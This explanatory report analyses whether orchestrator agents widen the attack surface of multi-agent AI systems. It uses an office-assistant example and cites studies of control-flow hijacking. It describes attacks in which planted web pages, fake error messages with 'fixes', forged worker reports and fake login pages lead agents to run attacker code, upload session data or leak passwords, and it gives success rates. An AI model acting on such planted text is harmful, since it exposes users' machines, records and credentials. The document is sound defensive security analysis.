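# Do orchestrator agents enlarge the attack surface of multi-agent AI systems, and when are fixed communication paths better?

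## Agents, orchestrators and the ways of connecting them

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more language-model agents that exchange messages to complete a task. Companies build them for programming, research, customer service and office work. Some have grown large. In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

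Designers of multi-agent systems have to decide how the next agent to act is chosen. A programmer can set the order in advance, or one of the agents, the orchestrator, can choose during the work based on the other agents' reports. A system with an orchestrator can adapt better to unexpected events, but text that arrives during the work can also change what the system does next, so some designers prefer not to use one.

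### Agents, tools and an office assistant

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a browser, a database or a program that runs code. According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent's three parts are the model, the tools, and instructions that define how it should behave. The model picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns. Some tools fetch information, and others take actions such as sending an email or updating a record. A tool can also be another agent, which the first agent calls much as it would call a search engine.

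In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat participants as separate agents if others can address them separately and their outputs affect one another. These agents may all share a single model and differ only in their instructions and tools.

Suppose a company gives its staff an office assistant with four workers. A worker is an agent that does one part of a task; many authors call it a "sub-agent" or "specialist".

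| Worker | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Public web pages | Open pages and follow links |
| Mailbox agent | The employee's email, including mail from strangers | Send email in the employee's name |
| Records agent | A private database of customers, staff and purchases | Run queries |
| Code runner | Files and scripts that reach it from the rest of the system | Execute programs on a company machine |

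Because of this division, the web reader, for example, takes in text from anyone but has no connection to the database. An orchestrator that can call all four agents would have the widest privilege in the system, even with no browser, mailbox or database connection of its own, because privilege means what a component can read or do, directly or by instructing another component.

### The four jobs of an orchestrator

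Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide for developers, describes an orchestrator as a central model that breaks a task down at run time, delegates the pieces to workers and combines their results. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) adds that it may also validate what the workers return. An orchestrator can therefore have four jobs: dividing the task, choosing which agent acts next, approving actions and combining the results.

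One model often does all four, but the Anthropic guide describes alternatives for each. A developer can divide the task beforehand, as in prompt chaining, where each model call processes the output of the one before. An ordinary classifier can choose the next step, sending refund requests down one path and technical questions down another. A few lines of code between two steps can check an intermediate result and halt the run. Code can also combine results, for instance by counting votes.

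The usual argument for an orchestrator is that it can divide up the work and choose how to handle it. Anthropic recommends one when the subtasks can't be predicted, such as when a code change affects an unknown number of files. Approval is less obviously a job for a language model, because a simple rule can decide when to pause without understanding the task. For example, OpenAI suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on criteria such as whether it can write data and whether its effects can be reversed, and using the rating to trigger a pause.

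Designers also vary how much an orchestrator decides. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. In one, the orchestrator writes a plan and a single worker carries it all out without reporting back along the way. In another, the worker returns control to the orchestrator after each action. What the worker reads can change the orchestrator's next instruction only in the second configuration.

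### Star, chain, mesh and fixed turns

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) models a multi-agent system as a directed graph, MAS = (*A*, *C*). *A* is the set of agents, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, and *C* is the set of connections, where *c*ᵢⱼ runs from agent *i* to agent *j*. Because each connection has a direction, a designer could let the records agent send figures to the code runner without letting the code runner send anything back.

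Hagag and colleagues compare three layouts of this graph. In a star, a central orchestrator relays every message and the workers never address one another. In a chain, the agents run in a fixed order and each receives the previous agent's output. In a mesh, agents message one another directly and none has authority over the whole system. With the office assistant's four workers, a star has eight directed connections (one to and one from the orchestrator for each worker), a chain has three, and a mesh has twelve. These counts alone are a poor guide to danger. Yang and colleagues treat the placement of authority separately from the layout, since the harm an attacker can do depends on what the reachable agents have permission to do.

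The graph shows which agents can communicate, but not always how the system determines which agent to call next. Triedman and colleagues treat these as separate questions. In a chain, the graph answers both, because every agent has one successor. In a star, the hub chooses among four workers each time control returns to it. A mesh has no orchestrator, but each agent's model still chooses the next agent at run time. OpenAI describes such a design, in which a triage agent reads a customer's question and hands the whole conversation to an orders agent, which takes over. "No orchestrator" can therefore mean either that every agent chooses the next one or that a programmer fixed the route beforehand, so a designer can learn little about chains from experiments on meshes.

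Agents can also take fixed turns, known as round robin, acting in a set sequence that repeats. AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft, offers this mode alongside its orchestrated ones. In all the layouts that Triedman and colleagues studied, however, each agent can see part of the others' past reasoning and actions. Fixing the order of turns therefore puts little restriction on what each agent reads before acting.

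The vocabulary is not settled. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "routing" for the choice of the next agent and "orchestration" for the overall structure in which routing happens. Baek and colleagues classify MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems whose agents pass a software project through successive stages, as pipelines. Qi and colleagues call the same two systems hybrids because a central written procedure constrains what the agents do. The disagreement is partly substantive, because if a written procedure can coordinate agents, then coordination can come from fixed paths and a fixed order of authority, with no agent assigned to it. This report calls that arrangement implicit orchestration.

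A graph of messages also omits some of the ways agents influence one another, such as by writing to a common database. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* lists this kind of shared state as a separate pattern, alongside the orchestrator with its sub-agents. Some graphs also change during the work. Chen (2026), in *Async multi-agent orchestration*, compares a fixed team, whose members exchange messages through a shared hub, with a design that creates new sub-agents as the work proceeds.

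### A harmless request

An employee asks the office assistant to find which of three suppliers quoted the lowest price for office chairs, including delivery, check whether the company has bought from that supplier before, and write back to ask for a delivery date.

The orchestrator divides this into parts: find the quotes, compare them, look up past purchases, send the reply. It calls the mailbox agent first. The mailbox agent returns two quotes and reports that the third supplier sent a spreadsheet it could not open. The orchestrator's plan has no step for a spreadsheet, so it calls the code runner to extract the figures. They turn out to be in euros, so it calls the web reader for the day's exchange rate and then the code runner again for the arithmetic. The third supplier is the cheapest. The records agent queries the database and finds two earlier orders, both of which arrived on time.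 The orchestrator then asks the mailbox agent for a draft, checks that it has the right address and reveals nothing about the rival quotes, and approves it. The mailbox agent sends the email. Finally, the orchestrator combines the findings into a short answer for the employee.

The original plan did not include opening the spreadsheet or looking up the exchange rate. A chain from the mailbox agent to the code runner, the records agent and back to the mailbox would have had no route to the web reader. It could have handled the spreadsheet only if its programmer had foreseen one.

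The workers' reports contained what Triedman and colleagues call data and metadata. Data are an agent's findings, such as a price or a row from the purchase table. Metadata are the status reports, error messages and progress updates that guide the system's next step. The price of the chairs was data and ended up in the answer. The mailbox agent's remark that it could not open an attachment was metadata. The employee never saw it, but it led the system to call the code runner, arguably the most dangerous of the four workers. A company that checked only the accuracy of the answers would leave the metadata unguarded. Separating data from metadata takes deliberate work when agents write to one another in free-form prose, because a finding and an error report can appear in the same paragraph.

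### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent will read, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. A December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies.

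Databases had a similar problem for years, in which attackers typed commands into fields meant for names or dates. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so programmers can prevent that attack with queries that keep the two separate. A language model has no such division. It receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Training the model and marking outside text make a successful injection less likely, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever rule it out.

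The damage an injection can do depends on what the agent has permission to do. Security engineers call a component a confused deputy when it is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

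The compiler's code was correct until its programmers gave it the extra permission. It then had authority from both its user and the company and, in Hardy's words, "no way to keep them apart". The mailbox agent is in much the same position when it opens a stranger's email while it has permission to send mail as the employee. An orchestrator can become a confused deputy without ever seeing the stranger's email, through a report from a worker that it has every reason to trust. Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused one can do.

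### The outsider and the malicious user

An outsider or a malicious user might want to misuse the office assistant. The outsider has no account and can only plant content that the assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. Yang and colleagues call this attacker an external adversary. Triedman and colleagues study this case, with well-behaved agents and an honest user who is the victim. A malicious user has an account and asks for something harmful. Hagag and colleagues study this second case, in which the attacker writes the request but cannot alter the models or the system's code. Yang and colleagues also describe attackers who control one of the agents or shared machinery such as the router or the coordinator. These attackers start with more access than an outsider or an ordinary user.

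At the company with the office assistant, the outsider might be a stranger whose email gets the assistant to forward customer records. The malicious user might be an employee who tells it to gather colleagues' home addresses and send them to a private account. In both cases private records leave through the mailbox agent, but the same protection will not stop both. If the assistant asks the employee to confirm every outgoing email, an attentive employee will refuse to forward customer records to a stranger, but a dishonest one will confirm their own request. Checking each step against the original request also works better against the outsider, because exporting a customer list stands out when the employee only asked about chairs. When the employee is the attacker, every step fits the request, so some part of the system has to recognise that the request itself is harmful.

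## What attack surface means and how the claim about orchestrators runs

Security engineers use "attack surface" to mean the set of points where an attacker can start. In an office assistant, for example, a stranger could start with a planted email and an employee with an account. The usual complaint about orchestrators is that they enlarge the attack surface. The term had a fairly exact meaning long before language-model agents existed, and whether the complaint is right depends a good deal on which part of that meaning is intended.

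### Entry points, channels and untrusted data

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, compares the security of two versions of a system by counting attack opportunities rather than bugs or vulnerability reports. From past attacks on Windows, they picked 20 features that attackers often used and gave each a weight. By this measure, Windows Server 2003 had a smaller attack surface than Windows 2000 or Windows XP, which matched its reputation. But choosing the features and weights required expert knowledge of Windows, so the method was hard to apply to other systems.

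In *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (2007), Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing replaced the expert's list by defining a system's attack surface as a triple ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩. *M* is the set of entry points and exit points, the routines through which data enters or leaves. *C* is the set of channels, such as network sockets, through which an outsider can connect. *I* is the set of untrusted data items, such as files and database records that the system shares with the attacker.

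A routine that takes data straight from outside is a direct entry point. A routine that receives that data from another entry point, direct or indirect, is an indirect one. For an outsider, the office assistant's direct entry points are the web reader and the mailbox agent. The orchestrator is an indirect entry point because it reads their reports, and the code runner becomes one when the orchestrator passes it a supplier's spreadsheet. The orchestrator is a direct entry point for a malicious employee, who can type requests to it. Indirect entry points are most of the problem in a multi-agent system, but when Manadhata and colleagues measured two file-transfer programs, they could identify only the direct ones because they found no tool that traced the others.

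They count system A's attack surface as larger than system B's only if each of A's three sets contains everything in B's and at least one contains something more. They prove that, all else being equal, A is then open to every potential attack on B and at least one other. By this definition, adding an orchestrator to a group of agents enlarges the attack surface if all the existing links are kept. Replacing a mesh with a star does not enlarge it in this sense, because the system gains an orchestrator but loses the routines by which the workers received one another's messages, so neither surface contains the other.

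For finer comparisons, Manadhata and colleagues weight each entry point, channel and data item by its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. They estimate a routine's damage potential from its privilege, and the attacker's effort from the access rights needed to reach it. An orchestrator that commands four workers and reads text from any stranger has high damage potential and takes little effort to attack.

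Adding up the weights can mislead, as they point out. A system with 1,000 entry points that each have a ratio of 1 gets a higher total than a system with one entry point with a ratio of 999, though most people would feel safer with the first. They did not expect such extremes among similar programs. A multi-agent system in which one agent can direct all the others may well be such an extreme, so the total matters less than the single worst entry point. For agents, a workable definition of the attack surface is the points through which an attacker can influence the system, weighted by what the attacker can reach from each.

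### Four senses of "larger"

People who say an orchestrator enlarges the attack surface could mean that it adds entry points. It adds only one. If outside text can travel through the whole office assistant, five components now read it instead of four.

They could also mean channels. Manadhata and colleagues use the word for connections between a system and its surroundings, but it also covers links between agents if one treats each agent as a system and the others as its surroundings. With *n* workers, a star has 2*n* one-way channels, a chain has *n* − 1 and a mesh has *n*(*n* − 1). For the office assistant's four workers, these formulas give the 8, 3 and 12 already counted. A star always has more channels than a chain. It has more than a mesh with two workers, the same number with three, and fewer with four or more. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems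 through Orchestration Traces*, cites a reported maximum of 300 sub-agents for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A star of that size would have 600 channels and a mesh 89,700.

A third sense is the privilege that an attacker can reach from untrusted input. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe every attack as a pair, an untrusted source and a "dangerous sink", such as a command line or a network connection, that can change or disclose something. The slides credit this way of thinking to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The office assistant has two untrusted sources, web pages and incoming mail, and three consequential actions, which are sending mail, querying records and running code. If the orchestrator reads every report and may call every worker, text from either source can lead to any of the actions, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 source-to-action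 pairs. (The count treats opening a web page as harmless. Strictly speaking, the address that an agent requests can carry data out as well.)

One of the six pairs, from incoming mail to outgoing mail, exists inside the mailbox agent even if nothing else is connected to it. The orchestrator creates the other five, as would a mesh or a badly ordered chain. If a chain runs from the web reader to the mailbox agent, then to the records agent and then to the code runner, all six pairs exist with only three channels. Fixed paths can reduce the number of pairs, but only if the designer chooses them for that purpose.

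Finally, "larger" could loosely mean a higher attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Experiments usually report this figure, and it isn't a measure of the surface at all. Manadhata and colleagues say that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. They compare their measure to a standard formula for risk,

risk = Σ *p*(*m*) · *d*(*m*),

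where *d*(*m*) is the ratio of damage to effort for entry point *m*, and *p*(*m*) is the probability that it has a weakness an attacker can exploit. Since nobody can predict that probability for ordinary software, they set it to 1 everywhere. An attack success rate is closer to an estimate of the *p* that they left out. A change of design can therefore raise exposure while lowering the success rate, or the reverse, and Hagag and colleagues say of interactions among agents that they change both the attack surface and the nature of failure.

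### The claim in four steps

Most of the published worry about orchestrators concerns reachable privilege. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The orchestrator reads text that attackers can influence.
2. It can command the combined privileges of its workers.
3. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
4. Therefore, adding an orchestrator widens the attack surface.

If "attack surface" means the privileges that untrusted text can reach, the conclusion that orchestrators enlarge it follows reasonably well. It does not follow that an orchestrator adds channels or that more attacks will succeed.

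Several publications make broad statements in support of the claim. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, says that every component in an agentic system "widens the attack surface". *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025), a survey, likewise describes each model as a potential way in for attackers. Chu (2026) goes further in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, arguing that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot gives adversaries more to exploit.

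These statements are probably true, but they apply to a web reader or a database as much as to an orchestrator. If they were a reason to remove the orchestrator, they would also be a reason to remove the mailbox agent. An argument against orchestrators in particular has to be based on what they read and what they can command.

### What the orchestrator reads

An orchestrator that adapts its plan relies on its workers' reports of what happened. Some of those reports describe, quote or summarise material that strangers wrote. Hijacking experiments have confirmed that text planted in such material can reach the orchestrator this way.

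An attacker might influence both the content of an agent's response and the identity displayed beside it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,890 tasks to test whether the displayed identity affects which response an orchestrator acts on. The paper reports that it does, based on 27,826 valid runs across 16 agent systems, and treats the displayed identity as an attack surface in its own right. Even when something was available to contradict a risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response in 72.0% of cases. This happened most often in the systems that ended up with the least harm, so an orchestrator can be easily misled even in a system with few harmful outcomes.

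The natural objection is that an orchestrator does not have to read prose. In the request for office chairs, the mailbox agent could have returned only a price as a number, a currency from a fixed list and a status code. Ordinary software could have rejected anything else, so the orchestrator would never see a sentence written by a supplier. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes such checks as contracts between the steps of a workflow. A contract might, for example, limit database queries to reading records or restrict financial transactions.

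Validated fields weaken the argument but leave some gaps. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that an attacker can hide instructions in a part of a valid message that the filter does not scan, such as its metadata. A free-text field for "notes" would again let instructions reach the orchestrator. A false value in the right format also gets through. For example, a supplier who falsely quotes one euro per chair will pass the check and steer the orchestrator towards choosing them. This is closer to ordinary fraud than to hijacking, and a human buyer might fall for it too.

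The bigger drawback is the loss of flexibility. The mailbox agent's report that it could not open a spreadsheet was useful because nobody had planned for it. A designer can add status codes for unreadable attachments or quotes in the wrong currency, but only if someone foresees those problems. A designer who adds a code for everything that might happen has more or less written the fixed workflow that the orchestrator was supposed to make unnecessary.

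Another option is the plan-once configuration that Hagag and colleagues tested. An outsider's email can then mislead the worker but cannot change the plan.

### The single point of trust

Wibowo and Polyzos make the case most pointedly by comparing orchestrators with predefined workflows. In a predefined workflow, a programmer has written the connections into the code. If an injection takes over one step, the attacker gets only the tools connected to that step. When an orchestrator directs the work, the connections "exist only as Orchestrator decisions". The integrity of the whole system then depends on the reasoning of one component, which they call a "Single Point of Trust".

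Wibowo and Polyzos conclude that access control becomes "probabilistic rather than deterministic". If the office assistant's programmer never built a route from the web reader to the code runner, no wording on a web page can lead to the company running a program. With an orchestrator in between, the outcome depends on the model's judgement each time. Even if the model judges correctly on 99 occasions out of 100, the company can no longer guarantee that web pages won't trigger code. Wibowo and Polyzos add that a compromised router can connect a user with few privileges to an agent with many, so the risk also comes from people with accounts.

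Baek and colleagues similarly argue that in hierarchical systems, a compromised orchestrator, delegation policy or routing mechanism can influence several workers at once. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners illustrate the damage with a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts, and whose output other agents come to rely on. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

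That agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The example only partly counts against orchestrators, because the procurement agent held the dangerous permissions itself, whereas an orchestrator may have no tools at all.

An orchestrator with no tools of its own still has the privileges of every worker it can instruct, unless something limits its instructions. Wibowo and Polyzos suggest removing sensitive agents from the list it can choose from, depending on the context, and checking each choice against fixed rules before it takes effect. For example, the system might remove the code runner from the list once the assistant has opened an email from a stranger. A rule that authority can only shrink as one agent delegates it to another has a similar purpose. With limits like these, the orchestrator still chooses among workers but doesn't always command their combined privileges, so the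 second step of the argument is false as stated.

The national agencies appear to think along these lines. In the same guidance where they warn about every added component, they also recommend separating an "Orchestrator", a "Reader" and an "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them, and defining explicit control flows to keep an agent's planning within bounds. The warning and the advice are compatible because splitting one powerful agent into three adds entry points but can reduce what an attacker reaches from each of them.

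An orchestrator should also be compared with whatever would replace it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that failure in one component can compromise an entire workflow, but it is referring to tools from 2023 and 2024 such as Auto-GPT, in which a single model planned the work and used every tool itself. Baek and colleagues likewise observe that a single agent concentrates authority and state. A company that removed its orchestrator and gave all four workers' tools to one agent would still have a single point of trust. That agent would also read strangers' emails in full while having direct access to the database and the code runner.

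### Instructions and data in one stream

The third step, that language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, has the best support of the three, because this weakness makes prompt injection possible. The UT Austin slides cite EchoLeak, a flaw found in 2025 in which one email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant send files out.

OpenAI, which sells agents, does not dispute the general point. In a blog post that Fortune (2025) quotes, the company says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the agent mode in its Atlas browser "expands the security threat surface". The Decoder reports that OpenAI called deterministic guarantees "challenging" but was optimistic that finding attacks early and responding fast could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody has eliminated either. The Decoder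 calls the comparison misleading.

In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, whereas earlier ones simply told the model to override its instructions. This is a particular problem for an orchestrator because its job is to act on workers' reports. A report that a supplier's file needs a small program to open it looks like a normal obstacle and contains no suspicious command for a filter to detect. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* notes that early systems held conversations between one user and one agent, while current ones mix in content from many sources. An orchestrator collects material from every source that its workers can read.

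Still, language models generally have this weakness, including the workers, the agents in a mesh that choose which agent acts next, and the models inside a fixed chain. It is an argument against orchestrators specifically only when they also have a great deal of privilege to misuse. The software around a model doesn't have to share the weakness. If ordinary code blocks mail to any address the employee has not used before, a stranger cannot receive the customer list, even after thoroughly confusing the model.

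Unreliability is also a matter of degree. A model that fails against one attack in ten thousand is much better than one that fails against one in ten, and would be good enough for many purposes. But someone who can send ten thousand different emails at almost no cost should still expect about one to work.

### Wider than what?

The conclusion about "adding" an orchestrator doesn't specify what was there before. If there were four workers that never communicated, the orchestrator clearly widens the attack surface, because it raises the number of source-to-action pairs from one to six. But those workers could not have compared the suppliers, looked up past orders and written the email on their own. The employee would have had to act as the orchestrator by carrying the results from one worker to the next.

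The claim is much weaker if the starting point is a mesh, because the number of pairs stays at six and the number of channels falls from twelve to eight. The direct links that the orchestrator replaces may also have been worse. Wibowo and Polyzos call the blast radius, meaning the extent of the damage from one compromise, "unbounded" in systems without central control, because a compromised agent can act on any of its peers directly and nobody checks intermediate results. A supervisor intercepts all communication, which makes it a natural place for checks but also a single point of failure. The *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* survey also associates compound vulnerabilities especially with decentralised layouts, but cautions that central coordination does not guarantee safety. That caution is fair, since an orchestrator that forwards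 whatever it receives provides no check.

The claim that orchestrators enlarge the attack surface is strongest when the comparison is a well-designed fixed workflow, where missing connections limit what a compromised step can do. Even there, Wibowo and Polyzos note that the design restricts what agents can do but not the data they pass along. Each step sends its output to the next, which treats it as trusted context, so malicious text introduced at the start can reach the last step. They call this a "Poisoned Pipeline". An attacker may therefore be able to mislead an agent even without control over which agents run.

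Baek and colleagues assess the designs similarly. Hierarchical control concentrates authority, but it can also help enforce policy centrally and separate privileges. In a pipeline, the boundaries between stages are good places for validation, but poisoned material also spreads through them.

The effect of an orchestrator is hard to isolate. Yang and colleagues point out that a change of architecture often alters several things at once, including layout, information sharing, authority and oversight. If a company replaces a star with a chain and also removes the database connection, either change could explain a drop in successful attacks. The paper recommends varying one feature at a time where possible. It also says that interaction does not always make a system less secure, and that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and what needs protecting.

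### Any one component or all five

Whether more components make an attack more likely to succeed depends on how many of them the attacker has to fool. Suppose the office assistant's five components, the orchestrator and its four workers, each have an independent 10% chance of being fooled by a given attack.

If fooling any one of them is enough, the attacker fails only when all five resist. The chance of success is

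1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

If the attacker has to fool all five, the chance is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 0.001%.

The two calculations use the same five components with the same individual weaknesses, but their results differ by a factor of about 41,000. People who see each agent as another way in for an attacker tend to have the first calculation in mind, while those who see each agent as another check the attacker must get past have the second. Most real attacks fall somewhere between, because some components can do serious harm alone and others only pass material along.

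The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the components fail independently. A company will often run all five on the same model with different instructions. Wording that fools the model in one role then has a good chance of fooling it in another, because both roles share the same training and any blind spots that came with it. In the extreme case, where an attack fools either every component or none, the chance of fooling at least one falls from 41% to 10%, while the chance of fooling all five rises ten-thousandfold, also to 10%.

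A much smaller overlap is enough to invalidate the second calculation. If 1% of attacks contain wording that works on the shared model in every role, the chance of fooling all five agents is at least 1%, a thousand times the figure under independence. For a system that relies on the agents to check one another, that 1% matters more than the 10%.

Using different models would help, but it does not guarantee that agents make errors independently. Yang and colleagues list shared models, prompts and sources of evidence among the causes of correlated behaviour. Two agents from different developers can make the same mistake if both rely on the same poisoned web page. Baek and colleagues warn that correlated failures can look like consensus, so an orchestrator that counts three agreeing workers as three pieces of evidence may have only one.

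The odds of fooling each agent also may not determine the odds of a successful attack on the system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) calls security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. In the office assistant, for example, a mailbox agent that accurately reports a stranger's email has done its job, but it has also passed the stranger's text to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator accepts that text as a reason to run a program, the code runner will carry out what looks like a proper order. The attack passes through three components but has to fool only the orchestrator, so its chance of success is 10% rather than the 0.1% that three independent barriers would give.

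## How outside content can steer an orchestrator

An attacker can get the office assistant to run a harmful program without direct access to the code runner. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues showed that planting text where a harmless worker will read it can be enough, because that worker's report can lead the orchestrator to call a more dangerous worker. Security researchers call this control-flow hijacking. It changes which agents the system calls and for what purpose, whereas an ordinary prompt injection changes what a single agent does.

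### An error message with a remedy

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a web page that an attacker has made to look like an error notice. According to the notice, the content will appear only after the visitor runs a short program. The web reader, which cannot run programs, does its job and reports that the page returned an error, along with the suggested fix.

The orchestrator treats this as a status report, the kind of metadata it uses to choose the next step. The task is unfinished, and one worker has hit an obstacle that another can apparently remove. The orchestrator therefore passes the program to the code runner, which executes it on a company machine.

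Calling the code runner was the right response to the supplier's unreadable spreadsheet, so a developer cannot simply train the behaviour away.

Triedman and colleagues found that the attack can succeed even when the individual agents refuse harmful actions and resist ordinary prompt injections. This is possible because no agent in the sequence faces the request that it would refuse. The web reader only describes a page, and does so accurately. The orchestrator never sees the stranger's page, only a report from its own worker. It becomes a confused deputy when it acts on that report by giving the code runner an order, which only the orchestrator is entitled to do. The stranger's text gains credibility each time a trusted agent passes it on, a process Triedman and colleagues call laundering.

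Hijacking can work even when an agent explicitly recognises the planted text as unsafe, according to *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations by the security firm Trail of Bits. A web-reading agent that cannot halt the run can only add a warning to its report, which the orchestrator may ignore.

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) gave models the same forged report, word for word, either as the result of a worker's task or as a message from a peer. The models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came from a worker and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came from a peer. If that holds generally, workers can mislead the hub of a star more easily than agents in a mesh can mislead one another, though 46% is still high.

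### The 2025 experiments

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, MetaGPT and CrewAI, another open-source framework, with four models from 2024. They ran each variant of the attack ten times and counted an attack as successful if the system executed the attacker's code. With GPT-4o, attacks using the planted web page succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time.

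In the published averages over the four models, the web attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework. Those averages seem to swap AutoGen's figures for web pages and local files, judging by the results for each model. If the results for each model are correct, the range is 45% to 77%.

Three older prompt injections almost never worked against the same systems. The models had apparently become good at resisting text that looks like an attack, but not text that looks like a routine obstacle.

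The near-zero result covers only three stock templates, and real attackers adapt, so it doesn't show how well models resist injection in general. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. They succeeded against every model, so the true gap between hijacking and ordinary injection is probably smaller than the 2025 figures suggest.

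### Fixed turns were no safer

AutoGen's fixed-turn mode let Triedman and colleagues compare a system that has an orchestrator with one that has none. Magentic-One is a ready-made AutoGen team whose orchestrator writes a plan, tracks progress and picks each agent. In Selector mode, a model picks the next agent by reading the conversation so far. These are the average success rates over the four models, calculated from the results for each model:

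| How the next agent is chosen | Planted web page | Planted local file |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One's orchestrator | 67% | 58% |
| Selector | 70% | 64% |
| Fixed turns | 77% | 58% |

The published averages have the two columns swapped, but they still show that fixed turns did no better than Magentic-One's orchestrator on either attack.

Taking away the orchestrator's choice of agent did not stop many of the attacks, which suggests that influencing that choice was not the main way attackers got in. With fixed turns, the other agents still see the web reader's report, and the code runner still gets its turn. The attacker no longer has to get anyone to call the code runner, and the attack succeeds if the code runner treats the planted text as part of its task.

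This is good evidence that removing the orchestrator is not enough to make a system safe. It is not evidence against fixed communication paths, because the experiment fixed the order in which agents acted but left the paths open. The agents had the same shared context and privileges in each version, so the number of source-to-action pairs did not change. Triedman and colleagues did not test a workflow in which nothing from the web reader can ever reach the code runner.

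The result also does not show that fixed turns are worse. With ten runs per variant, one run changes a variant's success rate by ten percentage points, so the difference between 67% and 77% may be noise.

### Newer models

The models in those experiments are now about two years old. The closest follow-ups from 2026 use newer models but change the attack, the attacker or the layout.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested Magentic-One again, with two versions of GPT-5.6. The attacks target replanning, when an orchestrator revises its plan after a worker reports a failure. Without added defences, the system blocked 35.0% of attacks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.8% with GPT-5.6 Terra, so most attacks succeeded.

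However, the attacker in that study controls one of the workers and can write its report freely. An outsider has to get planted text past an honest worker, which may summarise, shorten or flag it. The figures are therefore better read as a measure of how readily an orchestrator acts on a bad report than of how often an outsider would succeed.

In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) studied an attacker outside the system. They gave the same web tasks, tools and models to a single agent and to a team. A dispatcher picked the team's first specialist, and after that the specialists could delegate to one another, so the layout was a mesh. One of the attacks closely resembled the 2025 hijack. The agent hit an error at a shop's checkout and found a forum post with a fake fix, which led it to upload the user's session data to the attacker. The user had asked for online fixes, which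 made the attack easier.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell for the false remedy in 6% of runs as a single agent and 58% as a team. In another attack, which used a fake login page, GPT-5.4 gave away the user's password in 11% of runs alone and 69% as a team. The other three models leaked it in at least 92% of runs both alone and as a team, so their rates had little room to rise.

The team was sometimes less vulnerable than a single agent. GPT-5.2 fell for the false remedy in 75% of runs alone and 47% as a team. In most of the failed attacks on GPT teams, however, an agent had wrongly concluded that the system lacked a tool it needed, so the lower rate had little to do with caution. The same mistake would have caused a legitimate task to fail.

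Each percentage comes from 36 runs, enough to take the largest gaps seriously. The team had no central orchestrator, so dividing the work seems to create some of the risk by itself, because the agent that uploads a file no longer has information about what is in it or why another agent requested the upload.

Wang and Mannby tested two widely used programming assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They asked 180 questions about a fictional archive where they had planted forged records. A careful reader could spot two signs of forgery: the forged records were older than the records they supposedly corrected, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

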